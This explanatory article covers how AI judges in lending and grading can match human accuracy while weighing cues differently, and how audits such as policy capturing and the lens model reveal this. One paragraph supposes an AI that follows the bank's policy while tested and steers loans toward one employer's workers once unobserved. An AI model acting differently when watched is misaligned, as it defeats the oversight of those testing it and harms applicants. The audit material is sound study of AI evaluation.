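# Competent AI Judges with Different Values, and Which Audits Detect Them

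## What it means for a competent AI judge to have different values

An AI judge is an AI system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects people, texts or applications. Banks use AI judges to assess loans, employers to screen applicants, online platforms to moderate posts, and some journals and conferences to help review papers. Nearly all of this work involves weighing considerations against each other, and two judges who do it equally well can weigh them differently.

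### A loan officer and an AI

A loan officer considers how many years of steady income each applicant has had and how many years they have gone without missing a payment. Each of these is a cue, a piece of information about a case that a judge can use. The officer gives 2 points for each year of steady income and 4 for each year of clean repayment, and approves anyone with 36 points or more. The bank is considering an AI that gives 4 points for each year of steady income and 2 for each year of clean repayment, with the same pass mark.

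The points are weights. A weight is how strongly a cue moves a judge's decision when the other cues stay the same, and the ratio of two weights gives the tradeoff rate: how much of one cue makes up for the loss of one unit of another. For the officer, it takes two extra years of steady income to make up for one lost year of clean repayment. For the AI, six months are enough. So a nurse with eight years of steady income and three of clean repayment gets 28 points from the officer, who refuses her, and 38 from the AI, which approves her. A freelance translator with the same figures the other way round gets the loan from the officer and a refusal from the AI. (Real judges are seldom this tidy. The tenth year of steady income may count for less than the second, and then the tradeoff rate depends on where the applicant already stands.)

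The pass mark of 36 is the threshold, the score or probability at which a judge's decision changes from no to yes. Suppose the officer has a colleague who uses her weights but takes 5 points off every application. He approves fewer people, but he still counts one year of clean repayment as much as two years of steady income. He shows severity, a general tendency to score low or reject, whatever the case. Nobody could tell from his yes-or-no decisions alone whether he takes off 5 points or uses a threshold of 41.

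The AI must pass a quality check before the bank uses it on real applicants. The check usually measures accuracy against outcomes or agreement with human decisions. Suppose the AI and the officer approve the same number of loans, and borrowers repay 95% of the loans each approves. The AI passes because its accuracy matches the officer's, but many different sets of weights can predict repayment equally well, so the AI and the officer can still reach opposite decisions on both the nurse and the translator.

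Checking the AI against the officer's past decisions would not fully show whether they share the same values, because the same decision can rest on different priorities. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) includes pairs of replies to everyday dilemmas that give the same advice for different reasons. In one pair, both replies advise a parent to turn down a promotion, one because being present matters to the children and the other because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. When 121 participants chose which AI advisor to consult, they most often (40% of the time) picked one that argued from their own priorities but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the advisor that recommended their decision but argued from different priorities about 10 percentage points less often.

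The human standard is whatever the bank compares the AI with, which may be past human decisions, a written policy, later outcomes or the law. An AI can match one of these while differing from another.

### In what sense an AI judge has values

An AI judge has values in the limited sense that it trades one good against another in a stable pattern. This pattern doesn't show whether the judge experiences or intends anything. Researchers who study the values of language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI judges, tend to define values in a similar way. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) searched 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response. They relied on the pattern of responses and made no claim about what the model is like inside. *How Value Induction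 Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values as behavioural traits and denies that AI systems hold beliefs as humans do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses a similar idea from philosophy, David Chalmers's "quasi-beliefs", which an observer ascribes to a system from its behaviour while leaving open whether they are genuine beliefs.

A judge's decisions are better evidence of its values than anything it reports about itself. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial gaps between the preferences language models state and those their choices reveal. Similarly, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a 1954 study in which clinicians who judged patients' intelligence from inkblot tests could not accurately say how much weight they gave each cue.

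The evidence on whether a stable pattern exists is mixed. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that it does. In the study, 21 language models picked the better of two answers to a query, over 50,013 pairs, and separately compared the answers on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Cao and colleagues then fitted, for each model, the weights that best predict its overall choices from its attribute comparisons, a method psychologists call policy capturing. Weights fitted on one part of a model's choices closely matched those fitted on another, with reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 would be perfect. Weights of different models correlated at only 0.609 on average, so each judge weighed the attributes consistently but differently from the others. Cao and colleagues add that the weights describe the models' behaviour, not their internal computation.

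A change of task can alter the pattern, though. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The models' broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but their tradeoff rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. It is therefore safer to treat the judge as the model together with its instructions and task, so a bank that rewrites the prompt for its AI loan officer may end up with a different judge.

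### What value divergence is, and four things near it

Value divergence is a difference in two judges' tradeoffs that would remain if they had the same knowledge and skill. If the officer favours a clean record only because she believes it predicts repayment better, and would stop if the bank's figures showed otherwise, she and the AI disagree about a fact. If she accepts the figures and still holds that people who have kept their promises have a better claim to a loan, they differ in values. Distinguishing the two cases in practice requires experiments designed to do so.

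Plain error is the easiest case to distinguish from a difference in values. Suppose the AI mistakes a monthly wage on a payslip for a yearly one and refuses someone it would have approved by its own standards. Correcting the figure removes the disagreement.

Random inconsistency is harder to spot. If an officer approves an application on Monday and refuses an identical one on Friday, an AI that approved both will seem to disagree with her half the time. Psychologists call this false disagreement, meaning that the parties agree in principle but disagree in practice because one of them applies her own policy inconsistently. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer in which pairs of people began with conflicting weights and worked through a series of cases together. Their weights converged, but they kept disagreeing because each person had become less consistent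 in using the new weights, and this inconsistency caused more of the conflict than the difference in weights did. Comparing an AI with a single human decision per case therefore risks mistaking inconsistency for a difference in values.

Some unlawful discrimination is also value divergence. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports a matched-pair test, in which the judge decides the same case twice with only one feature changed. The prompt gave a man's credit score and called him either Black or white, and a language model acting as loan officer recommended an interest rate. The recommended rates differed by race. When the model instead decided whether to approve the loan, its confidence also differed by race, most of all for credit scores below 600, and the gap disappeared from about 650 upwards. The model therefore gave weight to race as a cue. If the bank's officers give race no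 weight, and no difference in knowledge explains the gap, then the gap is unlawful value divergence.

But the officer and the AI at the loan desk diverge even though neither considers race, sex or age. The law can also change while the AI's tradeoff rate stays at six months of steady income for a year of clean repayment. US credit regulation used to contain an "effects test", which prohibited practices that look neutral but do disproportionate harm, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it effective 21 July 2026. Suppose the AI's heavy weight on steady income shuts out more women than men, because more women in the district have had breaks in their earnings. The bank could have been in breach under the old wording but is not under the new one. For a home loan, the Fair Housing Act might still apply,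 since Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that, according to the Bureau, that statute does permit effects tests.

Value divergence also differs from having a concealed goal. An AI would have a concealed goal if it scored applicants by the bank's policy while staff were testing it, then steered loans towards one employer's workers once they stopped. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which urges caution with the language of intention, points out that deception requires an agent to mislead another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Value divergence doesn't require deception. The loan AI gives each factor the same weight in testing as in use, and the bank could find those weights if it looked.

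### Value drift

On the day the AI replaces the officer, the extra steady income needed to make up for one less year of clean repayment falls from two years to six months, although neither judge has changed. This is value drift, a change over time in the tradeoffs a decision process makes, and the handover from people to AI is one source of it.

The other source is later change in the AI or in the people. A supplier may replace the model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared successive versions of one model on a scale from deference to the user to caution about harm. Opus 4.6 sat 0.09 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 sat 0.24 towards caution. These shifts are small compared with the variation between conversations, and they were measured in chat, not lending, but an update alone was enough to produce them. People can change too.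 *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how repeated use of AI may gradually alter someone's patterns of judgment. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users who take a model's output for neutral information may adopt its values without knowing it. A loan officer who reads the AI's score before deciding is exposed to this risk, so monitoring over time has to cover the officer as well as the AI.

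*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) defines value drift more narrowly, as a shift in a simulated persona's position between its first two conversations and its whole conversation history. On the strict measure, between 1.9% and 6.4% of personas drifted, depending on the model. This tests whether a model can stay in character, which has little to do with which loan applicants it would approve.

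### Correspondence and coherence

When two competent judges differ, we can ask which is right by either of two standards that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished. Correspondence is the match between judgments and the facts, such as whether approved borrowers repay. Coherence is internal consistency. For example, a judge who ranks the nurse above the translator and the translator above a baker should rank the nurse above the baker. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, summarizes Hammond's argument that people often look irrational by the standard of coherence and well adapted by that of correspondence, so whether we judge them competent depends on the standard we use. Polonioli (2025) observes in *Moving LLM evaluation forward* that most tests of language models measure only correspondence.

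Coherence deserves more attention, because a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no tradeoff rate to discover. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, across twelve sets of choices for each model. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets on a lenient criterion and 8 on a strict one. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaged over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible and nearly identical hierarchy of values, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. An audit that averages a judge's choices before checking them for coherence can therefore report a hierarchy that the averaging created. The models answered without any preliminary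 reasoning, so a system that deliberates first might do better.

Passing such a test does not make a ranking right, and Wasson and colleagues do not say which ordering a model ought to hold. The officer and the AI are both perfectly consistent, and their borrowers repay equally often, so neither consistency nor correspondence favors one over the other. Correspondence also does not determine the threshold for lending. Any bank that lends under uncertainty will lend to some people who default and turn away others who would have repaid. With the same information, it can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. How many good applicants it should refuse to avoid one bad loan depends on how bad each mistake is, and for whom.

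Hammond met the problem in a dispute over police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that these caused worse injuries, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Dhami and Mumpower relate that Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman split the question: policy makers identified what mattered, which was stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, and the experts rated each bullet on those points. Hammond and Adelman then combined the ratings with equal weights and found a bullet that did better than the standard one on every count, which the city adopted. Firing tests could have shown that an expert's rating was wrong, but not that the weights should have been unequal.

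*Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, treats a tradeoff as legitimate when no external benchmark makes one side clearly correct and either side is compatible with accuracy, competence, honesty and the law. These are also the cases where AI and people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models often matched the majority of human choices in clear cases but diverged sharply from them in morally contested ones, so a quality check made up of clear cases would have missed the difference.

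Any study offered as evidence of different values therefore has to show that the AI passed a quality check and that its tradeoffs still differed after the researchers accounted for knowledge and skill. *JudgeProfile* provides fairly good evidence on the tradeoffs. When Cao and colleagues fitted every model's weights to the same attribute comparisons, the weights still correlated at only 0.575. But some of the disagreement was about facts, since models that preferred different answers agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The evidence on quality is weaker. On average, the models' choices matched the datasets' reference verdicts in only 66.48% of test pairs.

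## Why equal accuracy can hide different tradeoffs

The loan officer and the AI weight steady income and clean repayment in opposite ways, yet their borrowers repay equally often. This can happen because when a judge predicts an outcome by adding up cues, its accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of weights. Statisticians call this the flat maximum, because a graph of accuracy against the weights has a broad, nearly level top.

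### The flat maximum with two cues

Put each cue on a standard scale, where 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation better. Let r₁ and r₂ be the cues' validities, meaning their correlations with the outcome. Let ρ be the correlation between the two cues, and w₁ and w₂ the judge's weights. The judge's scores then correlate with the outcome at

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ)

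Suppose steady income and a clean repayment history each correlate at 0.4 with repayment of the new loan, and at 0.5 with each other. If one judge weights income three times as heavily as repayment history and another does the reverse, both judges' scores correlate with repayment at 1.6/√13, or 0.444. Equal weights give the highest possible correlation, 0.8/√3, or 0.462, so each judge achieves 96% of the maximum.

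One unit of steady income makes up for three units of clean repayment for the income-heavy judge, but only a third of a unit for the repayment-heavy judge, a ninefold difference. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on income and average on repayment, (2,0), scores 6 with the income-heavy judge and 2 with the repayment-heavy judge. An applicant with the reverse profile, (0,2), scores 2 and 6. If the cues follow a bell curve and each judge approves the half of applicants it scores highest, the two judges will disagree about roughly 18% of applicants.

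Accuracy changes little near the best weights because the judges' scores overlap so much. A judge's accuracy equals the best achievable correlation multiplied by the correlation between its own scores and the best possible scores. The latter correlation is 0.96 here. Most applicants who do well on one cue do fairly well on the other, so they get similar scores under any sensible weights. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) gives a short proof for any number of cues. If no weight is negative, a weighted sum must correlate with the plain average of the cues at least as strongly as the lowest row average in the cues' correlation table. That minimum is 0.75 in the loan example, and it rises as the cues become more alike.

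The effect may not hold when cues are negatively correlated. If steady income and clean repayment correlated at −0.5, a judge with equal weights would score 0.8 and the lopsided judges only 0.605. An accuracy check would then have a good chance of exposing the lopsided weights.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares human judges with formulas on five prediction tasks. For each task, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each cue counted. On average, the random formulas matched or beat the human judges on all five tasks. In one task, students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten facts about each. The judges' predictions correlated with the grades at 0.33, compared with 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal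 weights. Weights fitted to the data had a correlation of 0.69, but only 0.57 when tested on students outside the fitting sample. The choice of weights does affect accuracy, but much of what the best weights seem to gain can vanish on new cases.

### Equally good scorecards, different borrowers

The flat maximum mattered commercially to lenders because it suggested that one cheap scorecard could serve many of them. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992) reports a test with ten credit unions in the south-eastern United States. The researchers averaged the weights of five unions' scorecards to make a generic one, then compared it with the other five unions' own scorecards. In every case, the generic scorecard's predictive power was very close to that of the union's own.

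Applicants may care a lot about which scorecard a lender uses, even when the scorecards are almost equally accurate. In *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, Andreeva, Ansell and Crook studied applicants for the same retail card in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. They used the same 16 pieces of information to build a scorecard for each country and a generic one for all three. When each scorecard refused as many people as had actually fallen into arrears, the national scorecards classified only 62 more customers correctly than the generic one, or 0.1% of the test sample. But the choice of scorecard changed the decision for 7.7% of Belgians, 5.6% of Germans and 5.5% of the Dutch.

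The two scorecards also accepted different kinds of people. Belgians whom only the national scorecard accepted had a median age of 25, against 29 for those whom only the generic one accepted. The national scorecard favoured the self-employed, service workers and people living with their parents, while the generic one favoured industrial workers, divorced people and those renting flats. Nobody at the lender had decided to prefer one group to the other. The weights differed because the scorecards were built from different data, so this is evidence of how much tradeoffs can differ at equal accuracy, but not of different values.

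### Choosing from the Rashomon set

Computer scientists call the models that perform about equally well on a task the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting but credible accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the name into the field in 2001, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject. The set is usually defined as every model whose prediction error is within some small margin of the best model's, so its size depends on the chosen margin and measure of error.

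Models in the set can rely on quite different features. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares two such sets for the same task, one limited to decision trees and the other allowing several kinds of model. Most of the trees gave one feature either almost no importance or nearly the maximum, while many models in the broader set gave it an importance between 0.25 and 0.6.

Different weights don't always lead to very different decisions, though. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they found many similarly accurate models with different weights. These models agreed about individual inmates substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. An auditor therefore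 can't tell from the weights alone how many decisions change, and has to measure it.

Agreement among the models doesn't prove that their shared choice was the only good one. If 25 applicants are qualified for 10 places, there are over 3.2 million ways to fill the places with qualified people. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hospital choosing among 1,000 patients for a care programme with limited places. Two selections made by equally good models gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time. For pairs drawn from all the selections that would have served as many qualified patients, the figure was about 75%. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients, depending on the method used to search for models, got no place under any of the models found. If a bank tries several accurate models and they all refuse the translator, the refusals may only reflect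 a tendency that the models share.

Accuracy can narrow the choice to the Rashomon set, but something else has to determine which model is used. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make deliberately, by convention, or arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts a training run. Any of these can determine the model's tradeoffs. Singh and Castillo deliberately required that progress in rehabilitation never raise an inmate's risk score, and looked for models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups. The resulting models were still more accurate than the tool in use. Jain and colleagues note that US courts have sometimes expected firms to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy.

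### The threshold is a tradeoff too

Two judges can also agree on every applicant's chance of defaulting and still make different decisions, because they use different thresholds. If the probability of default is p, a loan brings the lender (1 − p) × gain − p × loss on average. The lender should therefore approve the loan when p is below

gain / (gain + loss)

If a default costs a lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender should refuse a loan when the probability of default exceeds 50%. If a default costs five times as much, the threshold falls to about 17%. Under medicine's version of this rule, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds harm/(harm + benefit). *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the medical rule to Pauker and Kassirer.

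Overall accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Imagine that two judges each decide the same 1,000 applications and make 150 mistakes:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused | 100 | 50 |
| Bad loans approved | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Cost if a bad loan is five times as bad as a lost good one | 350 | 550 |
| Cost if a lost good loan is twice as bad as a bad one | 250 | 200 |

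A commercial bank would probably prefer Judge A. A public lender meant to serve people whom banks turn away might accept the weighting in the last row and prefer Judge B. Most studies comparing classification methods assume equal costs, but Hand calls this assumption arbitrary and suspects that it is rarely appropriate.

Some lenders set their threshold by the number of good accounts needed to cover the loss on one bad account. At a ratio of 7 to 1, they lend when the chance of default is below 12.5%, and at 9 to 1, when it is below 10%. In the card data studied by Andreeva and colleagues, the first threshold led to the refusal of about 37% of applicants and the second about 45%. The researchers had no profit figures and picked these ratios to match the refusal rates they observed. The choice of ratio also affected which scorecard looked better. At 7 to 1, the generic scorecard caught more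 bad accounts, while the national ones refused fewer good applicants. At 9 to 1, the national ones did better overall.

An AI judge has a threshold even if nobody sets one. Liu and colleagues gave four open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman had a high or low risk of diabetes. The researchers could recover the women's actual risk from every model's internal activity about equally well, and about as well as standard statistical methods predict it. But when the models had no instructions about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, one flagged 98% of the women who had or would develop diabetes and 72% of those who would not, while another flagged 88% and 51%. Much of the difference lay in how readily the models answered "high".

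Telling the models what each error cost did not reliably fix this. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and wording, using three wordings and 11 cost ratios. In only 2 combinations, the model became more likely to say "high" as the stated cost of missed cases rose and less likely as the cost of false alarms rose. Both involved larger models given the original wording, and neither model passed when the instruction was paraphrased. These were older models answering without reasoning, on a single dataset, so current systems may well do better. A bank that writes its cost ratio into the prompt should still check that the model's decisions change when the ratio does.

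Error rates can differ because judges differ in ability as well as in threshold. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), AI models missed 19.4% of the moral content in texts, while human annotators missed 52.7%. The models' false alarm rate was 16.1%, compared with 10.1% for the annotators. The annotators were more reluctant to call something moral, but the models found much more moral content with only a modest increase in false alarms, so they were probably also better at the task.

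### What agreement statistics miss

Many quality checks compare an AI's scores with human scores and report a correlation. Correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together, so it stays the same if one judge takes 10 points off every score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI essay graders differed in severity by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, which their correlations with human scores could not show. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee similar tradeoffs. The income-heavy and repayment-heavy judges' scores correlate at 0.85, even though their tradeoff rates differ ninefold.

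The result also depends on which people provide the human standard. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The same AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. The crowdworkers do not appear to have been careless, since each one's ratings correlated with the others' at about 0.62. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the AI did. Larger versions of the judge agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowd.

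Narayanan doesn't establish why the groups differed. The procedure may be part of the reason, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Still, a report that an AI "agrees with humans" means little unless readers know which group of humans it was compared with.

Even when an AI is compared with the right people, the overall agreement rate can come mostly from easy cases. Suppose the loan officer and the AI make the same decision on 900 clear-cut applications and disagree on all 100 where the applicant has a steady income or a clean repayment record, but not both. Their overall agreement is 90%, even though they disagree on every application that requires weighing income against repayment history.

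*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a similar problem in AI judges that pick the best of several answers. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored four answers from 0 to 100 for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Landesberg then compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

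The gap arose because some prompts tended to get better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Recognising that one prompt has better answers than another raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. When the judge made that choice, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82, but the judge was no better at separating answers of similar quality.

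The scoring scale caused some of this. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of its comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% in a separate test on 7,000 pairs, and the judge captured 61% of the possible improvement instead of 21%. Direct comparison doesn't always help, though. In a stricter test with a fixed budget, comparing every pair among four answers did worse than scoring. Five other AI judges also had higher correlations overall than within prompts, though the best of them, GPT-5.2, reached 0.70 within prompts. An audit for value divergence should therefore report agreement on close cases separately, although none of these results show that the judges had different values from the people behind the reference scores.

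### When choices match and weights do not

An AI can react to a change of circumstances as people do but weigh the cues differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with 12 language models and about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They started from a theory of how people shop, in which someone buying jam in an organic farm shop is likely to treat it as a luxury and care more about quality and less about price. In a convenience store, the same person treats jam as a staple and cares more about price.

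The researchers took 100 products, such as a chef's knife, and wrote five versions of each at increasing price and quality. They then used five kinds of description to suggest that the purchase was either for pleasure or practical, such as calling it a treat or an ordinary purchase, or paying with a gift card or from a bank account. To measure how much price and quality mattered, they raised the more expensive product's price in ten steps, up to double, and separately varied its quality in five steps.

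The models' choices matched what the theory predicts for people. All 12 models chose the more expensive product more often when the description suggested pleasure, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. They would have passed a quality check that covered only their choices.

The weights, however, often did not shift as they should in people. The researchers could measure them for 10 of the models, which gave 50 combinations of model and description. A description that suggested pleasure should make the model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations, just one occurred in 62%, and neither occurred in 12%. If each weight had been equally likely to move up or down at random, about 25% would have matched on both.

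A model's choices can shift without the change in weights seen in people. A description can also make the model favour the more expensive product regardless of its exact price and quality, much as a lenient officer adds points to every application. Sun and colleagues separated this general preference from changes in sensitivity to price and quality by fitting both in the same regression.

Incoherence does not explain the mismatch well, because every model the researchers could measure preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of description. Doubling the relative price of the more expensive product cut its share of choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. The models also seemed to sort purchases into types, as people do according to the theory. The descriptions had the most effect on products that were neither clearly luxuries nor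 clearly staples. In seven smaller models, preceding a neutral question with eight pleasure purchases instead of eight practical ones raised the more expensive product's share of choices from 49% to 74%.

More capable models were not reliably closer to people. The larger Qwen models reacted less to the descriptions than the smaller ones, but the largest Gemma model reacted about three times as strongly as the smallest. When four Qwen models reasoned before answering, all four showed the human pattern of weights for the one description that was close to an instruction on how to think about the purchase. Reasoning had inconsistent effects for the other descriptions.

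The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from theory and earlier consumer research and did not put the same questions to human shoppers, so we don't yet know how far the models differ from real shoppers on these purchases. Every model saw the same prices and product descriptions, so missing product information can't explain why the models' weights moved in different directions.

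## Recovering a judge's weights from its decisions

An auditor can estimate a judge's tradeoffs from its decisions, but not from its accuracy score. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1950s. The method needs only the cases and the decisions, so it also works on a commercial AI whose inner workings are secret.

### The lens model

The method comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to explain perception. People can't directly perceive how far away a house is, so they infer the distance from cues such as its apparent size. Any of these cues can mislead, and together they act as a lens between the observer and the house. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, credits the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider and describes how Kenneth Hammond extended it to professional judgment. In Hammond's 1955 example, ten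 clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. One side of the lens relates these features to the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the other relates them to a psychologist's estimates. The median psychologist's estimates correlated with the test scores at 0.47.

In the loan example, one side of the lens model relates steady income and a clean repayment history to whether borrowers repay, and the other relates them to the officer's decisions. An auditor can therefore compare the officer's weights with the weights that best predict repayment, or with the AI's.

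Policy capturing takes four steps. The auditor lists the cues that both judges can see, then collects both judges' decisions, preferably on the same few hundred applications. Next, the auditor runs a regression for each judge to find the weights that best reproduce that judge's decisions. If the officer writes down her scores, the regression should return 2 points for a year of steady income and 4 for a year of clean repayment. If she only says yes or no, the auditor can use logistic regression, which estimates how much each cue changes the odds of approval. Finally, the auditor compares the two sets of weights.

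The units matter in that comparison. Researchers often put all cues on a standard scale to make it easier to compare income in euros with employment in years, but each weight then depends on how much its cue varies among the applicants. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for weights in the cues' original units, because these don't change when the correlations between cues do. A bank also needs the original units to work out how many years of income make up for a year of clean repayment.

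### The lens model equation

Hammond and his colleagues also developed an equation that breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the outcome. The other terms are:

- **Re**, the predictability of the task: the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- **Rs**, the judge's consistency: the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
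- **G**, matching: the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- **C**, the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something useful that the sums miss, such as a cue that the analyst left out.

Suppose Re is 0.8 and C is 0. The officer's weights are close to the ones that best predict repayment (G = 0.95), but she applies them unevenly (Rs = 0.70). Her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.70, or 0.532. The AI has less suitable weights (G = 0.70) but applies them almost identically every time (Rs = 0.95). Its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.8 × 0.95, which is also 0.532. The AI's greater consistency is realistic, since He, Leng and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that language models often label texts more consistently than people do.

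An accuracy check can't distinguish these two judges, but with perfect consistency the officer's accuracy would rise to 0.76 and the AI's only to 0.56. A bank that replaced her with the AI would gain consistency but lose her better weights. It could get both by using a formula built from her past decisions, a technique known as bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping, which replaces a judge with a formula that applies the judge's own weights with perfect consistency, usually improves accuracy. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and bootstrapping would have raised it to 0.64. The average judge had a G (the match between the judge's weights and the best weights) of 0.81 and an Rs (consistency) of 0.80. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann,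 Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reviewed 31 studies, including one in which 43 bank loan officers predicted corporate bankruptcies with an accuracy of 0.51. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws raised the average G from 0.63 to 0.77, so uncorrected figures can make a judge's weights look worse than they are.

The equation can also compare two judges directly, with one judge's decisions replacing the outcome. If the officer and the AI had exactly the same weights, G would be 1. With C at 0, their decisions would still correlate at only 0.70 × 0.95, or 0.665. All of the disagreement would come from inconsistency, mostly the officer's.

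Because of the flat maximum, a high G doesn't guarantee similar tradeoffs. Some researchers therefore compare the weights themselves, using cosine similarity. This treats each judge's list of weights as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the income-heavy and repayment-heavy judges, with weights of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, it is 0.6. But a high cosine similarity can hide a large difference. The officer's weights of 2 and 4 and the AI's of 4 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, although one year of clean repayment is worth four times as much steady income to the officer as to the AI.

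### A court and a bank

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used policy capturing to compare language models with two organisations. The first was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of its decisions on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features on matters such as delay and legal counsel. Ten models then read a structured profile of each case and decided whether there had been a violation.

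The cosine similarity between each model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, the model that had coded the cases. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast were also above 0.8, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would resemble the court.

Models with weights more like the court's also agreed with more of its rulings. Across the ten models, each tested with three versions of the prompt, similarity of weights and accuracy correlated at 0.85. Some correlation was likely, because both measures compare the models with the same rulings. The correlation also makes the study weak evidence that the models have different values, because those whose weights differed more from the court's tended to be less accurate and may have known less about how the court decides.

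Two of the three prompts were meant to bring the models' weights closer to the court's. One described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, based on its weight in the court's past decisions. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, and the gains were statistically significant for three: 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano, 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.18 for Minimax M2.7. This could mean that these models had lacked information, although a model with different priorities might also follow such an instruction. The other prompt listed how each model's weights had differed from the court's and instructed the model to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by about as much as it had with the cue descriptions, but Grok, which had started close to the court, fell by 0.35.

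In the second study, five of the models classified applicants in a well-known set of German loan records as good or bad credit risks, using 20 cues. Weller and Barkett reported results for 600 cases, half of them good risks:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Rated good risks |
|---|---|---|---|
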